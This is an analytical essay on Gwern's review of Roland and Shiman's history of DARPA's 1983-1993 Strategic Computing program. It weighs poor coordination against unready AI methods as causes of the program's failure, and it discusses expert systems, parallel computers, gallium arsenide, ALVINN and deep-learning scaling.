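# Gwern's "ARPA and SCI: Surfing AI" and the failure of DARPA's Strategic Computing program

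## The program, its history and Gwern's review

Strategic Computing was a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on it, hoping to build machines that could see, understand speech, reason and plan, but the program did not produce such machines. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote a history of the program, *Strategic Computing* (2002), which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen reviewed in an online essay, *ARPA and SCI: Surfing AI*. (DARPA was called ARPA in some periods, and SCI stands for Strategic Computing Initiative.) The historians and Gwern agree on most of the facts but disagree about why the program fell short.

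### The plan of 1983

The idea came from Robert Kahn, an electrical engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn believed that three fields were ready for rapid progress: microelectronics, computers with many processors, and artificial intelligence. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million on them over six years. At first he argued for each field on its own merits. In his second draft, of May 1983, he arranged them as a hierarchy in which each layer supplied the one above.

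DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, supported Kahn but doubted that Congress would pay for research that didn't promise military products by specific dates. While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper told Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, to rewrite the proposal. The result, DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, is dated 28 October 1983 and contains the diagram that people in the program later called the pyramid.

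| Level, from the top | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goal | A broad base of machine intelligence technology |
| Military applications | Autonomous vehicles, Pilot's Associate, Battle Management |
| Intelligent functions | Vision, speech, natural language, expert systems, navigation, planning |
| Computer architecture | Parallel computers, and processors specialized for signals or symbols |
| Microelectronics | Chips of silicon and of gallium arsenide, which withstands radiation better |
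| Infrastructure | Networks, research machines, design tools, and foundries that make chips to order |

Kahn expected progress to rise from the bottom of this diagram. Cooper and Conway wanted the applications at the top to set the requirements for the levels below. For example, a vehicle that has to see the road needs vision software of a certain quality, that software needs a computer of a certain speed, and the computer needs chips that are small enough and use little enough power to work in the vehicle. DARPA therefore linked the levels' timetables, so a delay in one could hold up the others.

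### Expert systems and parallel computers

DARPA thought expert systems had seen "the most stunning" of the recent advances in AI. An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from human experts, to the facts of a case. Its knowledge base holds the rules, and its inference engine finds rules whose "if" parts match the known facts and adds their "then" parts as new facts.

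DARPA's own example was finding one's way through a city with a map and landmarks. One rule might be that if the church tower is straight ahead and the map shows the church to the north, you are facing north. Another might be that if you are facing north and your destination is to the east, you should turn right. Once someone enters that the tower is straight ahead, the engine applies the first rule, records that the traveler is facing north, and finds that the second rule now applies. Engineers call each application of a rule a "firing" and measure an expert system's speed in firings per second.

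The approach appealed to the military because people could change the rules without rebuilding the program. DARPA described a radar, used by both sides in a recent conflict, that was supposed to track any aircraft maneuver. Enemy pilots began approaching in groups of four and then splitting off in four directions, which made the radar jitter around the middle of the group and lose all of them. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not enter it. Programmers at home had to write new software and send it by air, which took several days even as a crash effort.

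Expert systems and machine vision needed far more computing power than existing machines offered. Most computers then had a single processor that carried out one instruction at a time, and DARPA expected advances in circuitry to make such machines at most 20 to 30 percent faster each year. A parallel computer divides a task among many processors working at once. To find the edges in a picture of 1,000 rows, for example, it can give ten rows to each of 100 processors.

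Reasoning is harder to divide among parallel processors than image processing, where much of the work on one patch of a picture is independent of the rest. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn wrote in his May 1983 draft that programmers can split up a numerical calculation before it starts, whereas a program that manipulates symbols has to be split up while it runs. So he knew from the outset that faster parallel hardware would help AI less readily than it would help scientific calculation.

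### The three applications

DARPA chose one application for each of the armed services. The army's became the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving test vehicle later built by the contractor Martin Marietta. DARPA imagined a scout that could cross up to 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, planning its route from a digital map, avoiding obstacles, recognizing landmarks and reporting what it found. Navigation alone would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule firings a second, when systems of the day averaged 2,000 rules and 50 to 100 firings a second. Vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional machines could execute 30 to 40 million. The computing hardware had to fit into 15 cubic feet at most and run on less than a kilowatt.

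Self-steering robots were still slow when the program began. In one university experiment, a robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor. DARPA estimated that reaching walking pace would take about a thousand times more computing power, even without rough ground or bad light.

The Pilot's Associate, intended for the air force, was a set of expert systems that would take over routine chores in a combat aircraft, watch for early signs of malfunction and advise on tactics. The pilot would talk to it in cockpit noise of up to 115 decibels. Monitoring the basic flight systems alone could take several thousand rules, processed perhaps 100 times faster than the technology of the time allowed.

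Battle Management was for the navy. It would assemble a picture of the fighting around an aircraft carrier, suggest what the enemy intended, simulate possible responses and explain their merits to the commander. Once the commander chose one, it would write the operations plan. DARPA estimated that the system would need 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second.

These figures were less exact than they look. DARPA obtained the vehicle's requirements by scaling up from laboratory experiments, which assumes that a method that works with 2,000 rules will work with many more on a faster machine. DARPA was aware of the risk and wanted applications of realistic size partly to guard against surprises in scaling up. It also warned that rules per second were only for comparison, since later rules would be more complex.

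### Japan, the money and the end of the program

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with human-like intelligence. Kahn cited the project in his first proposal, and it proved the most effective argument in Congress. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning about the project in 1983. Feigenbaum also told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged Cooper to spend much more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

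Cooper and Kahn did not share the alarm. They had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. This helps explain the plan's bold promises, since Cooper was seeking new money from people who thought the country was falling behind. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

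DARPA budgeted $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third, and estimated about $600 million for the first five years. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending over the decade at $1 billion. In January 2026, *ARPA and SCI* gave the total as $1,000,000 in 1993 dollars, which is a thousand times too low. This is probably a typo, since Gwern calls the sum "still real money" even compared with the military budget.

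By 1993 the program's leaders had abandoned its weaker parts and regrouped the stronger ones under the name "high performance computing". Their goal had changed from machine intelligence to "grand challenges", very large problems in science and engineering. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program failed because its parts never connected. John Alic (2003), in *Computer technology*, a review of their book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, thinks it is misleading to call the program a failure, because it mixed research with development, few measures of success suit that mixture, and complex technologies can take decades to mature. But he agrees that supercomputers for numerical work were a long way from the original goal.

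### How the book came about

DARPA commissioned the history. An intermediary approached Roland, a professor at Duke University, in March 1992, while the program was still running. Steven Squires, then head of the computing office, wanted the historians to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues and to tell the story from the staff's point of view. Roland and Shiman insisted on using other evidence. Roland suspects that each side left their first meeting believing the other had given way.

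Negotiating the first contract took eight months, mainly because DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript the agency could accept, while Duke would promise only the historians' best effort. Howard Frank, a later director of the office, saw no advantage in sponsoring the work. He thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use a critical one. He cancelled the contract, relented, and then withdrew support again. Roland ended the project early, he and Duke covered the shortfall, and MIT Press published the book.

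The historians never got the free access to records that DARPA had promised. They saw more than an outsider could have obtained through the Freedom of Information Act, but their best documents came from the garages, attics and basements of former employees. When they asked for e-mail files, the usual response was laughter. Roland thought DARPA's staff could not understand why anyone would want such material, and he did not suspect a cover-up. In a passage Gwern quotes, the historians asked their interviewees to name one document from the program that could be taken at face value, and they could not think of any.

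The one good effect of the quarrel was that the book did not appear as an authorized account. Its evidence is still uneven. The program's veterans wanted to talk about technology and resisted questions about people and politics, although the historians organized much of their story around individual managers. Alic complains that the historians do not cover the technologies in much depth. Gwern also dislikes the emphasis on managers but finds the technical material adequate and well done. Most of the review's case against the historians' explanation comes from that material.

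### Gwern's essay

Gwern found the book through a footnote in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, a 2018 paper by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues on the "ARPA model" of research funding, in which program managers have wide freedom to design programs, choose projects and steer them. Azoulay and his colleagues wrote in the footnote that, to their knowledge, Roland and Shiman were the only academic researchers ever to have had internal access to DARPA's archives. Gwern was surprised that such a well-known agency had only one such history, and looked up the book.

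Other accounts include Nilsson's (2013) chapter on the program, *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, and Roland mentions an earlier book, co-written by Arthur Norberg, on the Pentagon's support for computing from 1962 to 1986. Outsiders can also compare DARPA's published promises with the machines that followed. But they cannot easily check why managers inside the agency made particular decisions, such as ending one contract and keeping another. On such points Gwern depends on Roland and Shiman, so agreement between the essay and the book is not independent confirmation. Gwern does have some separate knowledge of the period's AI from reading many 1980s computing journals and magazines while writing Wikipedia articles in 2009.

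Gwern wrote *ARPA and SCI* in 2018, according to a footnote ("as I write this in 2018"). The essay now links to material on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so Gwern has revised it since. Its comments on how well neural networks respond to more computing power may therefore reflect later events.

Gwern argues that Strategic Computing missed its main goal because the AI methods of the 1980s did not work well enough, and that better management could not have made them work. The faster computers did arrive, but expert systems could not make use of them. On this view, an agency of DARPA's size can speed up technologies that are already maturing but can seldom force one that is not ready.

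## Two explanations: unconnected parts or unready technology

Gwern's explanation implies that DARPA's managers made few mistakes, but Roland and Shiman think the managers got a good deal wrong, beginning with the plan. Roland and Shiman judge the program by what they call connection, meaning that the layers of the pyramid had to work together, and the people building them had to coordinate with each other and pass their results on to companies and the armed services.

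### Push and pull in one plan

Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how research leads to useful machines. Kahn wanted to fund chips, parallel computers and AI broadly and then see which applications became possible. He would not predict what these would be or when they would arrive. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose explorers wouldn't have needed to go if they had known what they would find. Cooper had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and wanted targets, dates and measures of progress. He thought that a concrete goal, such as a working assistant for pilots, would drive the research.

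According to Roland and Shiman, either approach can work, but the 1983 plan set Kahn's pyramid beside Cooper's timeline of dated milestones and never reconciled them. Engineers therefore had to start designing the applications before the computers and software for them existed. Research that they could count on to arrive on schedule would hardly be exploring the unknown, but without that assurance they would have to build with existing products, and the applications would no longer drive the research. For example, planners expected to run battle simulations on the Butterfly, a parallel computer that DARPA was funding at Bolt, Beranek & Newman, although its evaluation was not due until the spring of 1986.

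DARPA signed the contracts for the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the wrong order. It hired Martin Marietta in August 1984 to build the vehicle, but signed the first contracts for the underlying vision research only in January 1985, followed by MIT's in August 1985 and three more in 1986. DARPA had also added a demonstration of the vehicle in May 1985, six months before the one originally planned. Martin Marietta had no time for experimental technology and bought most of its components ready-made. Later demonstrations kept its engineers cautious, since a failure would have been embarrassing. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the research it was supposed to advance and used up money that DARPA might have spent better on that research.

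This is some of their best evidence, because it rests more on dated contracts than on managers' memories. But the delay did not stop Carnegie Mellon University, which started its road-following work in October 1984 without waiting for its contract.

### Eight ways of running the program

Cooper never made clear whether Conway worked for Kahn or for him. Kahn remembered Cooper calling their relationship "creative tension", but Kahn and Conway fought for control through the first half of 1984, and the program had no unified leadership. In July Cooper moved the program out of Kahn's office and into his own. By November he had set up a separate office for applications and put Conway there. That kept her and Kahn apart, but it also separated the people building the applications from the people doing the research they needed.

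Conway left DARPA in March 1985, Cooper in July and Kahn in September. For over a year, until June 1986, the program had no office or head of its own. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to manage it between 1983 and 1993.

| Source of the scheme | How it would bring the parts together | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA tradition | Back risky projects with large possible gains | It justified the program's ambition but gave no guidance on linking projects |
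| Robert Kahn | Follow promising results, with the overall design in his head | He left no written method for his successors |
| Robert Cooper | Let the applications set the requirements | Applications began before the technology they needed |
| Lynn Conway | Coordinate through panels, working groups and reviews | Her conflict with Kahn ended hopes of a compromise |
| Ronald Ohlander, AI program manager | Pay one contractor to assemble the components that others developed | He left in 1985, and his successors did not apply it consistently |
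| Saul Amarel, head of computing from 1985 to 1987 | Reunite research and applications in one office | He spent much of his time defending the budget |
| Jack Schwartz, head of computing from 1987 to 1989 | Fund the technologies that were already advancing | He withdrew support from fields that lagged |
| Stephen Squires, head of the parallel computing work | Start small, raise funding as projects succeed, and change one component at a time | It was arguably the most successful scheme, but he never set it out for others to use |

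Ohlander's scheme shows how hard it was to make researchers cooperate. He expected Carnegie Mellon to combine vision software from the other contractors into one system. The university decided it could develop what it needed itself, and that software written elsewhere was hard to integrate and didn't work well outdoors. Ohlander's successor considered making cooperation a condition of further funding, but dropped the idea.

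Money ran short soon after the founders left. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget by 1990. He exempted missile defense and military personnel, so other defense programs had to take larger cuts. Between January and July 1986 Strategic Computing's funds in DARPA's main computing offices fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. Funding for the whole program peaked at $132 million in 1988, below the $150 million a year that DARPA had planned.

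Squires had to choose what to save, and he cut the money for prototypes of new parallel computers by less than 4 percent while cutting the rest of his program, including general-purpose software, programming tools and performance modeling, by 86 percent. DARPA also bought fewer of the experimental machines, which slowed the development of software for them, and some applications teams never got the parallel computers they expected. According to Roland and Shiman, some insiders believe the cuts explain why the program did not achieve more. On this account, AI failed to use the new computers partly because DARPA stopped paying for work that might have connected the two.

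### Gwern's case for unready technology

In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern accepts that turnover and political interference may have disrupted the program, but calls this "shooting a dead horse". Gallium arsenide chips, expert systems and robots disappointed DARPA because they didn't work, were too hard to build, or needed more computing power than anyone had. Gwern adds that bad results are easier to disguise in medicine or psychology than in robotics, where everyone can see a machine hit a tree.

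The best evidence for this view is that the faster computers did arrive, and expert systems remained useful for narrow tasks but still did not become the general reasoning programs that DARPA wanted. If poor coordination had been the main obstacle, later researchers could have built those programs by running the same AI methods on much better machines.

Gwern's diagnosis does not depend entirely on hindsight, because some experts doubted the technology before the founders left and the budget fell. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the program's military uses. Two panel members dissented: Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the Mitre Corporation. Roland and Shiman report that both doubted AI was as ready as the plan suggested. Brooks feared that DARPA would waste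 a generation of young scientists "as they beat fruitlessly on unripe real problems".

The historians' own account also weakens the argument from the software cuts. Kahn had noted in 1983 that symbolic reasoning was hard to divide among processors, and it remained hard because in most such problems each step depended on the one before. Better programming tools would have helped with the problems that could be divided, but not with the rest.

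Management seems to have mattered more within individual projects. The navy's Battle Management project at Pearl Harbor became the most successful of the original applications. Experienced officers tried the software on data from the fleet's headquarters and told the developers what to change. DARPA planned and paid for the Autonomous Land Vehicle without the army, which showed little interest in it. Roland and Shiman conclude that an application needs the support of its future users. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since expert systems are much better suited to helping plan fleet movements than to seeing a road. But it suggests that good management could get more out of methods that already worked to some extent. Gwern's claim that people had little to do with the failures is too strong for cases like these.

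### Technological determinism

Gwern also has a broader complaint about how historians explain technology. Technological determinism is the view that the state of technology, more than people or politics, decides what gets built and when. A determinist would say that DARPA started Strategic Computing because chips, parallel computers and AI had all advanced far enough to make it worthwhile. Many historians and sociologists prefer the view that technology is socially constructed, meaning that institutions, politics and personalities shape which technologies people develop. They would point to Reagan's military buildup, the fear of Japan and the particular skills of Kahn and Cooper. They would say that with different people in charge, DARPA might have built something else or nothing.

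Roland and Shiman write in their introduction that determinism "has been discredited, but it refuses to go away". Gwern thinks this is a common pose among historians, who treat an interest in people as sophisticated and an interest in physical limits as naive. A historian with this attitude may give a quarrel between two managers as much weight as a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Relying on documents and interviews may make this more likely, because a quarrel makes a better story and leaves more to quote.

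The complaint is only partly fair. The book's first three chapters are named after Kahn, Cooper and Conway, but in the introduction the historians also mention criticism of social construction and say that the best scholarship considers both technology and its context. They raise the dispute mainly to ask why DARPA started the program, whereas Gwern asks why it fell short. Fear of Japan, for example, helps explain why Congress paid for thinking machines, but it can't explain why nobody managed to build them.

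*ARPA and SCI* makes the historians sound more convinced of determinism than they are. It says that they end up accepting it "somewhat reluctantly", and their final chapter does contain statements to that effect. They write that the managers' story "appears to be one driven by the technology" and that the program "went where the technology allowed it to go". But in the main passage that Gwern quotes, they go on to ask whether some technological imperative turned the program from machine intelligence to high performance computing, and they do not answer. They present determinism as one way of seeing the results, and then say that the program failed "for want of connection". On the last page, after the passages that Gwern quotes, they add that the program's history "remains silent on the issue of agency in technological development", meaning that they don't think this case can settle how far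 people steer technology.

On that last page, however, Roland and Shiman come close to Gwern on a different point. They compare Strategic Computing with the Apollo program. The Apollo spacecraft had more than seven million parts, but NASA either had them or knew roughly how to make them. When one part held back the whole system, which the historian Thomas Hughes calls a reverse salient, NASA could bring it up to standard by spending more on it. In research, someone has to invent the components first, and no plan can arrange in advance how they will fit together. Strategic Computing promised such a plan, and Roland and Shiman find it "hard to see how it might have succeeded".

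Neither the historians nor Gwern believes that a better manager could have carried out the 1983 plan. The historians blame its promise to coordinate inventions that nobody had yet made, while Gwern blames the AI methods themselves. Although these explanations are similar, only the first suggests that a looser program with the same methods might have come much nearer to machine intelligence. If the methods were the problem, that program would also have failed.

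"Want of connection" also covers two kinds of failure. Sometimes both parts existed but nobody joined them, as when budget cuts kept parallel computers from the applications teams. At other times one part was missing. DARPA wanted a generic expert system, a single reasoning program that would work in any field once loaded with that field's knowledge, but no contractor managed to build one. Better coordination can fix only the first kind of failure. The historians therefore explain better why the program failed to use some of the technology it had. But the applications depended on expert systems and computer vision that nobody could supply, so Gwern has the better explanation of why the program missed its main goal.

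### The case of gallium arsenide

Gallium arsenide is a useful test because politics clearly did interfere with it. Chips made from it withstand radiation better than silicon ones and could in principle run faster. Kahn's draft of May 1983 proposed one or more pilot production lines, each making 100 wafers a week. (Wafers are the thin discs that manufacturers cut into chips.) In the program's first full year, nearly 30 percent of its money went to microelectronics, most of it for gallium arsenide production lines.

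DARPA may have put gallium arsenide into the plan for political reasons. In his review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Alic writes that the Pentagon had given another program, on very high speed integrated circuits, a near-monopoly on silicon chip research. Most observers thought DARPA turned to gallium arsenide more because of this than because the material resists radiation. Alic believes that Roland and Shiman missed this.

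Strategic Computing then lost most of this work for political reasons. In March 1983 Reagan had announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. Cooper did not believe it would work and feared that it would draw money from DARPA's other projects and attract unwelcome attention. In 1984 he transferred DARPA's missile defense research, along with the gallium arsenide work, to the new organization running the initiative. DARPA kept a few projects, including a share in a second production line, but by the end of fiscal year 1986 microelectronics accounted for only 4 percent of Strategic Computing's spending.

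DARPA had already left another promising chip technology, the Josephson junction, out of the final plan for technical reasons. The junction is a very fast switch that uses little power but has to operate near absolute zero. It proved hard to manufacture and maintain, and IBM had cut back its research. Roland and Shiman take the two cases to show that both research results and Washington politics can upset a plan.

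Gwern doubts that the transfer explains why gallium arsenide never displaced silicon. Whatever one agency decided, companies had strong commercial reasons to look for a replacement as silicon circuits became harder to shrink. The supercomputer maker Cray bet heavily on gallium arsenide for its Cray-3. Yet the material was still in "a small niche" in 2018, when Gwern wrote *ARPA and SCI*, long after Cooper's 1984 decision.

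DARPA might still have gained something by keeping the gallium arsenide work. The military wanted chips that could survive radiation, and the material could be valuable for that without replacing silicon everywhere. But the loss can't explain the failure to achieve machine intelligence, because computers became fast enough without gallium arsenide. DARPA's 1983 plan called for gallium arsenide components running at 200 megahertz, and silicon processors later passed a gigahertz, five times that speed.

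## When to back a technology: surfing, scaling and deep learning

If better management could not have made the AI of the 1980s work, DARPA's choice of which technologies to fund mattered most. Jack Schwartz, a New York University mathematician who took over its computing office in late 1987, had firm views on this choice. He thought DARPA's staff overrated their influence. A senior IBM official had just told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year merely to keep up with Japanese mainframes, and Schwartz thought the government's programs were "a drop in the bucket" by comparison.

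### Swimmers and surfers

Schwartz said that DARPA followed a "swimmer model", in which an agency chooses a destination and struggles toward it whatever the currents. DARPA had chosen machine intelligence and was swimming against the current. Schwartz preferred a "surfer model", in which the agency would look for technologies that were already gathering speed and fund those, since a modest sum could have a large effect there.

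He thought machine intelligence was possible, but he objected to AI because computers were still too slow and, more importantly, the existing algorithms that worked on small problems did not scale to large ones. More money could not supply the missing ideas. He compared the program to trying to row to the moon, which adding rowers would not make possible.

In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern describes DARPA's managers in general as surfers, who follow growing trends, drop dead ends and help inventions get from the laboratory into use. Schwartz had contrasted surfing with swimming to criticize the agency. Each description fits part of the record. Roland and Shiman think Kahn's habit of following promising results was not so different from Schwartz's approach, but the 1983 plan, with its three applications and dated milestones, was what Schwartz meant by swimming.

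A manager can also set a fixed goal in a field that is already moving quickly. Squires, who ran the parallel computing work, wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second by 1996. Intel and Sandia National Laboratories reached that speed late that year by linking 7,264 Pentium processors.

### How Schwartz's choices turned out

Schwartz's decisions are a fairer test of the advice to ride waves than examples chosen in hindsight, when it is easy to pick the technologies that succeeded. He made his decisions between 1987 and 1989, before he could know the results.

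| Field | What Schwartz did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Cut funding from $5.2 million in 1988 to a planned $3 million by 1990 | Narrow planning programs proved useful, but nobody built the generic expert system |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Ended it | Carnegie Mellon continued the research with its own vehicle, the NavLab |
| Speech recognition | Raised funding | It became a commercial product |
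| Neural networks | Started new research programs | They became the basis of modern AI, but only decades later |
| Parallel computers | Moved money toward them | The approach succeeded, but its best-known company went bankrupt |

The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Most of these choices look good today. The cut to expert systems is the most debatable, because soon after Schwartz left, DARPA started a logistics planner called DART, which the military used to move troops to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Some people say DART saved enough money to justify everything the program had spent on AI. Schwartz was right that more money would not produce a general reasoning program, but a method can still be worth applying after it has stopped advancing.

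Schwartz's way of judging progress was less impressive than his results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon once spent half an hour showing him figures on three years of progress in speech, navigation and language. He replied that he saw no improvement because he "didn't see any new ideas". He then raised the NavLab's budget anyway, partly because of the prestige of Takeo Kanade, a professor who worked on it. His enthusiasm for parallel computers was also partly personal, since he had helped to develop one in New York and first dealt with DARPA when he applied for Strategic Computing money to pay for it.

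He had a better reason for supporting speech recognition, whose researchers were creating standard tests. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon's system could recognize 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, but it needed ten times as long as the speaker took to say them. By the fall of 1989 the Sphinx system could recognize as many words with 94 percent accuracy, almost as fast as people spoke. That trend was visible at the time. Without regular tests like these, a funder can easily mistake a few good demonstrations for steady progress.

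The neural-network programs fit the surfer model less well. In 1987 neural networks were a revived idea with few practical results, and Schwartz funded them because he wanted new approaches. An agency that only followed existing trends would not have made this small bet on a technology that might take off.

### Thinking Machines and the missing network

Schwartz was enthusiastic about parallel computers but had limited money for them. In 1989 DARPA could spend only $5 million on getting the new machines to researchers, half as much as the year before. The most famous was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis had designed at MIT and his company, Thinking Machines, developed with DARPA's support. The second model, introduced in 1987, had about 65,000 very simple processors. DARPA placed at least sixteen of these machines with various organizations.

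In the spring of 1993, critics complained that DARPA favored Thinking Machines and Intel, which together had about two-thirds of the market for such computers. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that DARPA had not taken part in any major purchase of new machines from their rivals. It also said that DARPA had focused too much on hardware while the software was still "too primitive" to make the machines useful. Squires lost his job that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. Some observers thought DARPA's support had protected the company from the market for too long.

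Gwern still counts parallel computing as a big success, because the program helped show that companies could build, program and sell machines with thousands of weak processors. Modern computers look little like the Connection Machine, whose processors each handled one bit at a time. Graphics chips now contain thousands of much more powerful processing units. DARPA was right about the field but favored a company and a design that did not last, which shows that predicting a technology's growth is not enough to predict who will profit from it.

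The program largely missed computer networking, which grew even faster. Kahn wanted networks in the plan, but Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's networking research, declined to join. He already had enough funding, and he worried that a billion-dollar program would attract scrutiny and opposition in Washington. By the time Strategic Computing added networking in the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation was leading government support for it.

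This was a strange omission for a program about connecting technologies, but it may have done little harm. DARPA kept funding Leiner's research, which contributed to the internet, and staying outside the program kept that research clear of its politics. The episode is a better argument against large labeled initiatives than against DARPA's judgment of technology, because Kahn had seen the potential of networking very early and the manager in charge thought his researchers could pursue it better outside the program.

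### Why deep learning could use the computers

Gwern's main lesson concerns what a method does with more computing power. DARPA had assumed that expert systems would improve as computers got faster.

A faster computer can apply rules more quickly, but it can't write them. MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing infections, took 20 person-years to build and had only 475 rules. At that rate, the 20,000 rules that DARPA wanted for Battle Management would have taken more than 800 person-years. Better tools could reduce the labor, but people still had to extract the knowledge from experts and put it into words. Adding rules also created more combinations to search and keep consistent. And the rules used symbols such as "road" or "tree", so another program had to find the roads and trees in a camera's picture.

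Deep learning gets its knowledge from examples, so nobody has to write down what a road looks like. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, measures its errors and adjusts the connections to reduce them. More examples give the network more to learn from, and more computing power allows a larger network or longer training. The calculations also divide well among parallel processors, unlike those in most symbolic reasoning.

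As evidence, Gwern cites experiments in which Facebook and Google increased the number of training images from millions to hundreds of millions or billions. The networks kept improving at their assigned task, and what they learned became more useful for other tasks too. Saul Amarel, Schwartz's predecessor, had said there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving". Gwern replies that one kind of neural network now comes close, since people use it for tasks ranging from picking out objects in images to translating languages.

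Good engineering can also mislead. Gwern studied the specialized computers that AI researchers used in the 1980s and came to admire their operating systems and programming tools, but was less and less impressed by the AI algorithms that ran on them. In deep learning, by contrast, the software was clumsy but the methods kept producing better results. A visitor to an AI laboratory in 1985 could easily have taken the quality of the tools as a sign that the AI itself was ready.

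Two parts of this account are out of date, and both changes strengthen the contrast with expert systems. The essay describes large experiments as costing a few million dollars in computer time, which was trivial next to global research spending. The largest training runs now cost far more, so an agency with DARPA's budget could not lead this field by paying for computing power alone. Gwern also thought deep learning struggled most with rules and logical reasoning, which researchers had designed expert systems to handle. AI systems have since proved important open conjectures in mathematics, so that weakness is no longer a good reason to prefer hand-written rules.

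### ALVINN: a method that came early

Strategic Computing paid for some of the research that later succeeded. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a neural network that steered Carnegie Mellon's NavLab, a converted Chevrolet van. A Strategic Computing contract titled "Road Following" paid for part of the work, and Pomerleau trained the network on the Warp, a parallel computer that the program had also supported. The project connected hardware, AI and vehicles in a way that Roland and Shiman found missing from the program as a whole.

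ALVINN was a tiny network that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 intermediate units, and output one of 45 steering directions. Collecting enough pictures of real roads would have been difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew artificial ones, varying the road's width and curvature, the shadows and the obstacles. After 40 passes through 1,200 of these pictures, the network was tested on new artificial roads, and its output was within two steps of the correct direction about 90 percent of the time.

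ALVINN drove the van accurately for 400 meters at half a meter per second on a real path through a wooded part of the campus. The university's conventional vision software drove the same course twice as fast, but it had the advantage of running on the Warp, while ALVINN used an ordinary onboard computer. Once the road generator existed, training ALVINN took half an hour, whereas Pomerleau reports that the conventional software had taken many months of programming and adjustment to reach a similar level.

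The test was very limited, since the van drove one path in sunny fall weather. The conference version of Pomerleau's paper, *ALVINN*, adds that the network could become confused at a fork, swinging between the two directions. It had no map and could not plan a route. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* soon described an improved version that learned in under five minutes by watching a human drive, and could handle paved and unpaved roads. ALVINN also drove on highways in light traffic at 55 miles per hour, according to VisionBib's computer vision bibliography, *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*, which lists Pomerleau's 1992 thesis. That is about 50 times its speed on the wooded path, although highways are in some ways easier to steer on.

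ALVINN counts against Gwern's claim that "none of this could have been done in the 1980s". Some of it was done then, with the program's own money, so the basic method already existed. DARPA might have learned more by spending more of its expert-systems money on neural networks.

Gwern cites an explanation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for why they did not work well at the time. Computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some details of the networks wrong. More funding might have helped researchers correct the details sooner and paid for more data, but it could hardly have made computers fast enough. At the 20 to 30 percent a year that DARPA expected from conventional computers, a thousandfold speedup takes 26 to 38 years. Parallel computers could have shortened the wait, but no budget within DARPA's reach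 could have closed the gap by 1993.

Neural networks were both underfunded and early. A better choice of projects might have produced useful road-following software some years sooner, and perhaps some of the later discoveries about training. It would probably not have given DARPA its scout vehicle, which had to do much more than follow roads.

### From test vehicles to Waymo

A project can miss its own goals and still contribute to a later success. Gwern calls the program's vehicle research a direct ancestor of the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of races for driverless vehicles that began in 2004, and doubts that Waymo, Google's driverless car company, would exist without those races. Driverless vehicles arrived far later than DARPA had planned, but when Gwern wrote, Waymo's cars were regularly carrying passengers in Arizona and had driven millions of miles without a death or major injury.

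The link between the races and Waymo is fairly strong. According to a news article, *Alvinn self driving car 1989 cmu navlab* (2016), Chris Urmson worked with Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon and built on the NavLab's technology when he led the university's team to victory in DARPA's 2007 urban race. He then joined Google and became head engineer of its self-driving project. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles had come second and third in the 2005 desert race.

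The evidence that Strategic Computing led to the races is weaker. Gwern says only that DARPA may have found the mixed results of the earlier vehicles encouraging. The people and the laboratory link the two efforts to some extent, but they don't show why DARPA decided to hold a race. Other research also led to driverless cars. In Europe, Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues built cars that drove long distances in heavy traffic in the 1990s, with support from a large European research project. Carnegie Mellon's desert vehicles also relied on satellite positioning and laser sensors that were much better than anything available to DARPA's engineers in 1985.

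Even if the link is real, it does not justify every failed project. Carnegie Mellon's research vehicle had the clearest descendants of any part of the program, and there students and professors could try different methods without Martin Marietta's schedule of public demonstrations. Schwartz ended the demonstration vehicle and gave the research vehicle more money, and later history supports both decisions. When a technology is not ready, a funder can still keep skilled people working on it at low cost, without promising a product.

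### What a forecaster can use

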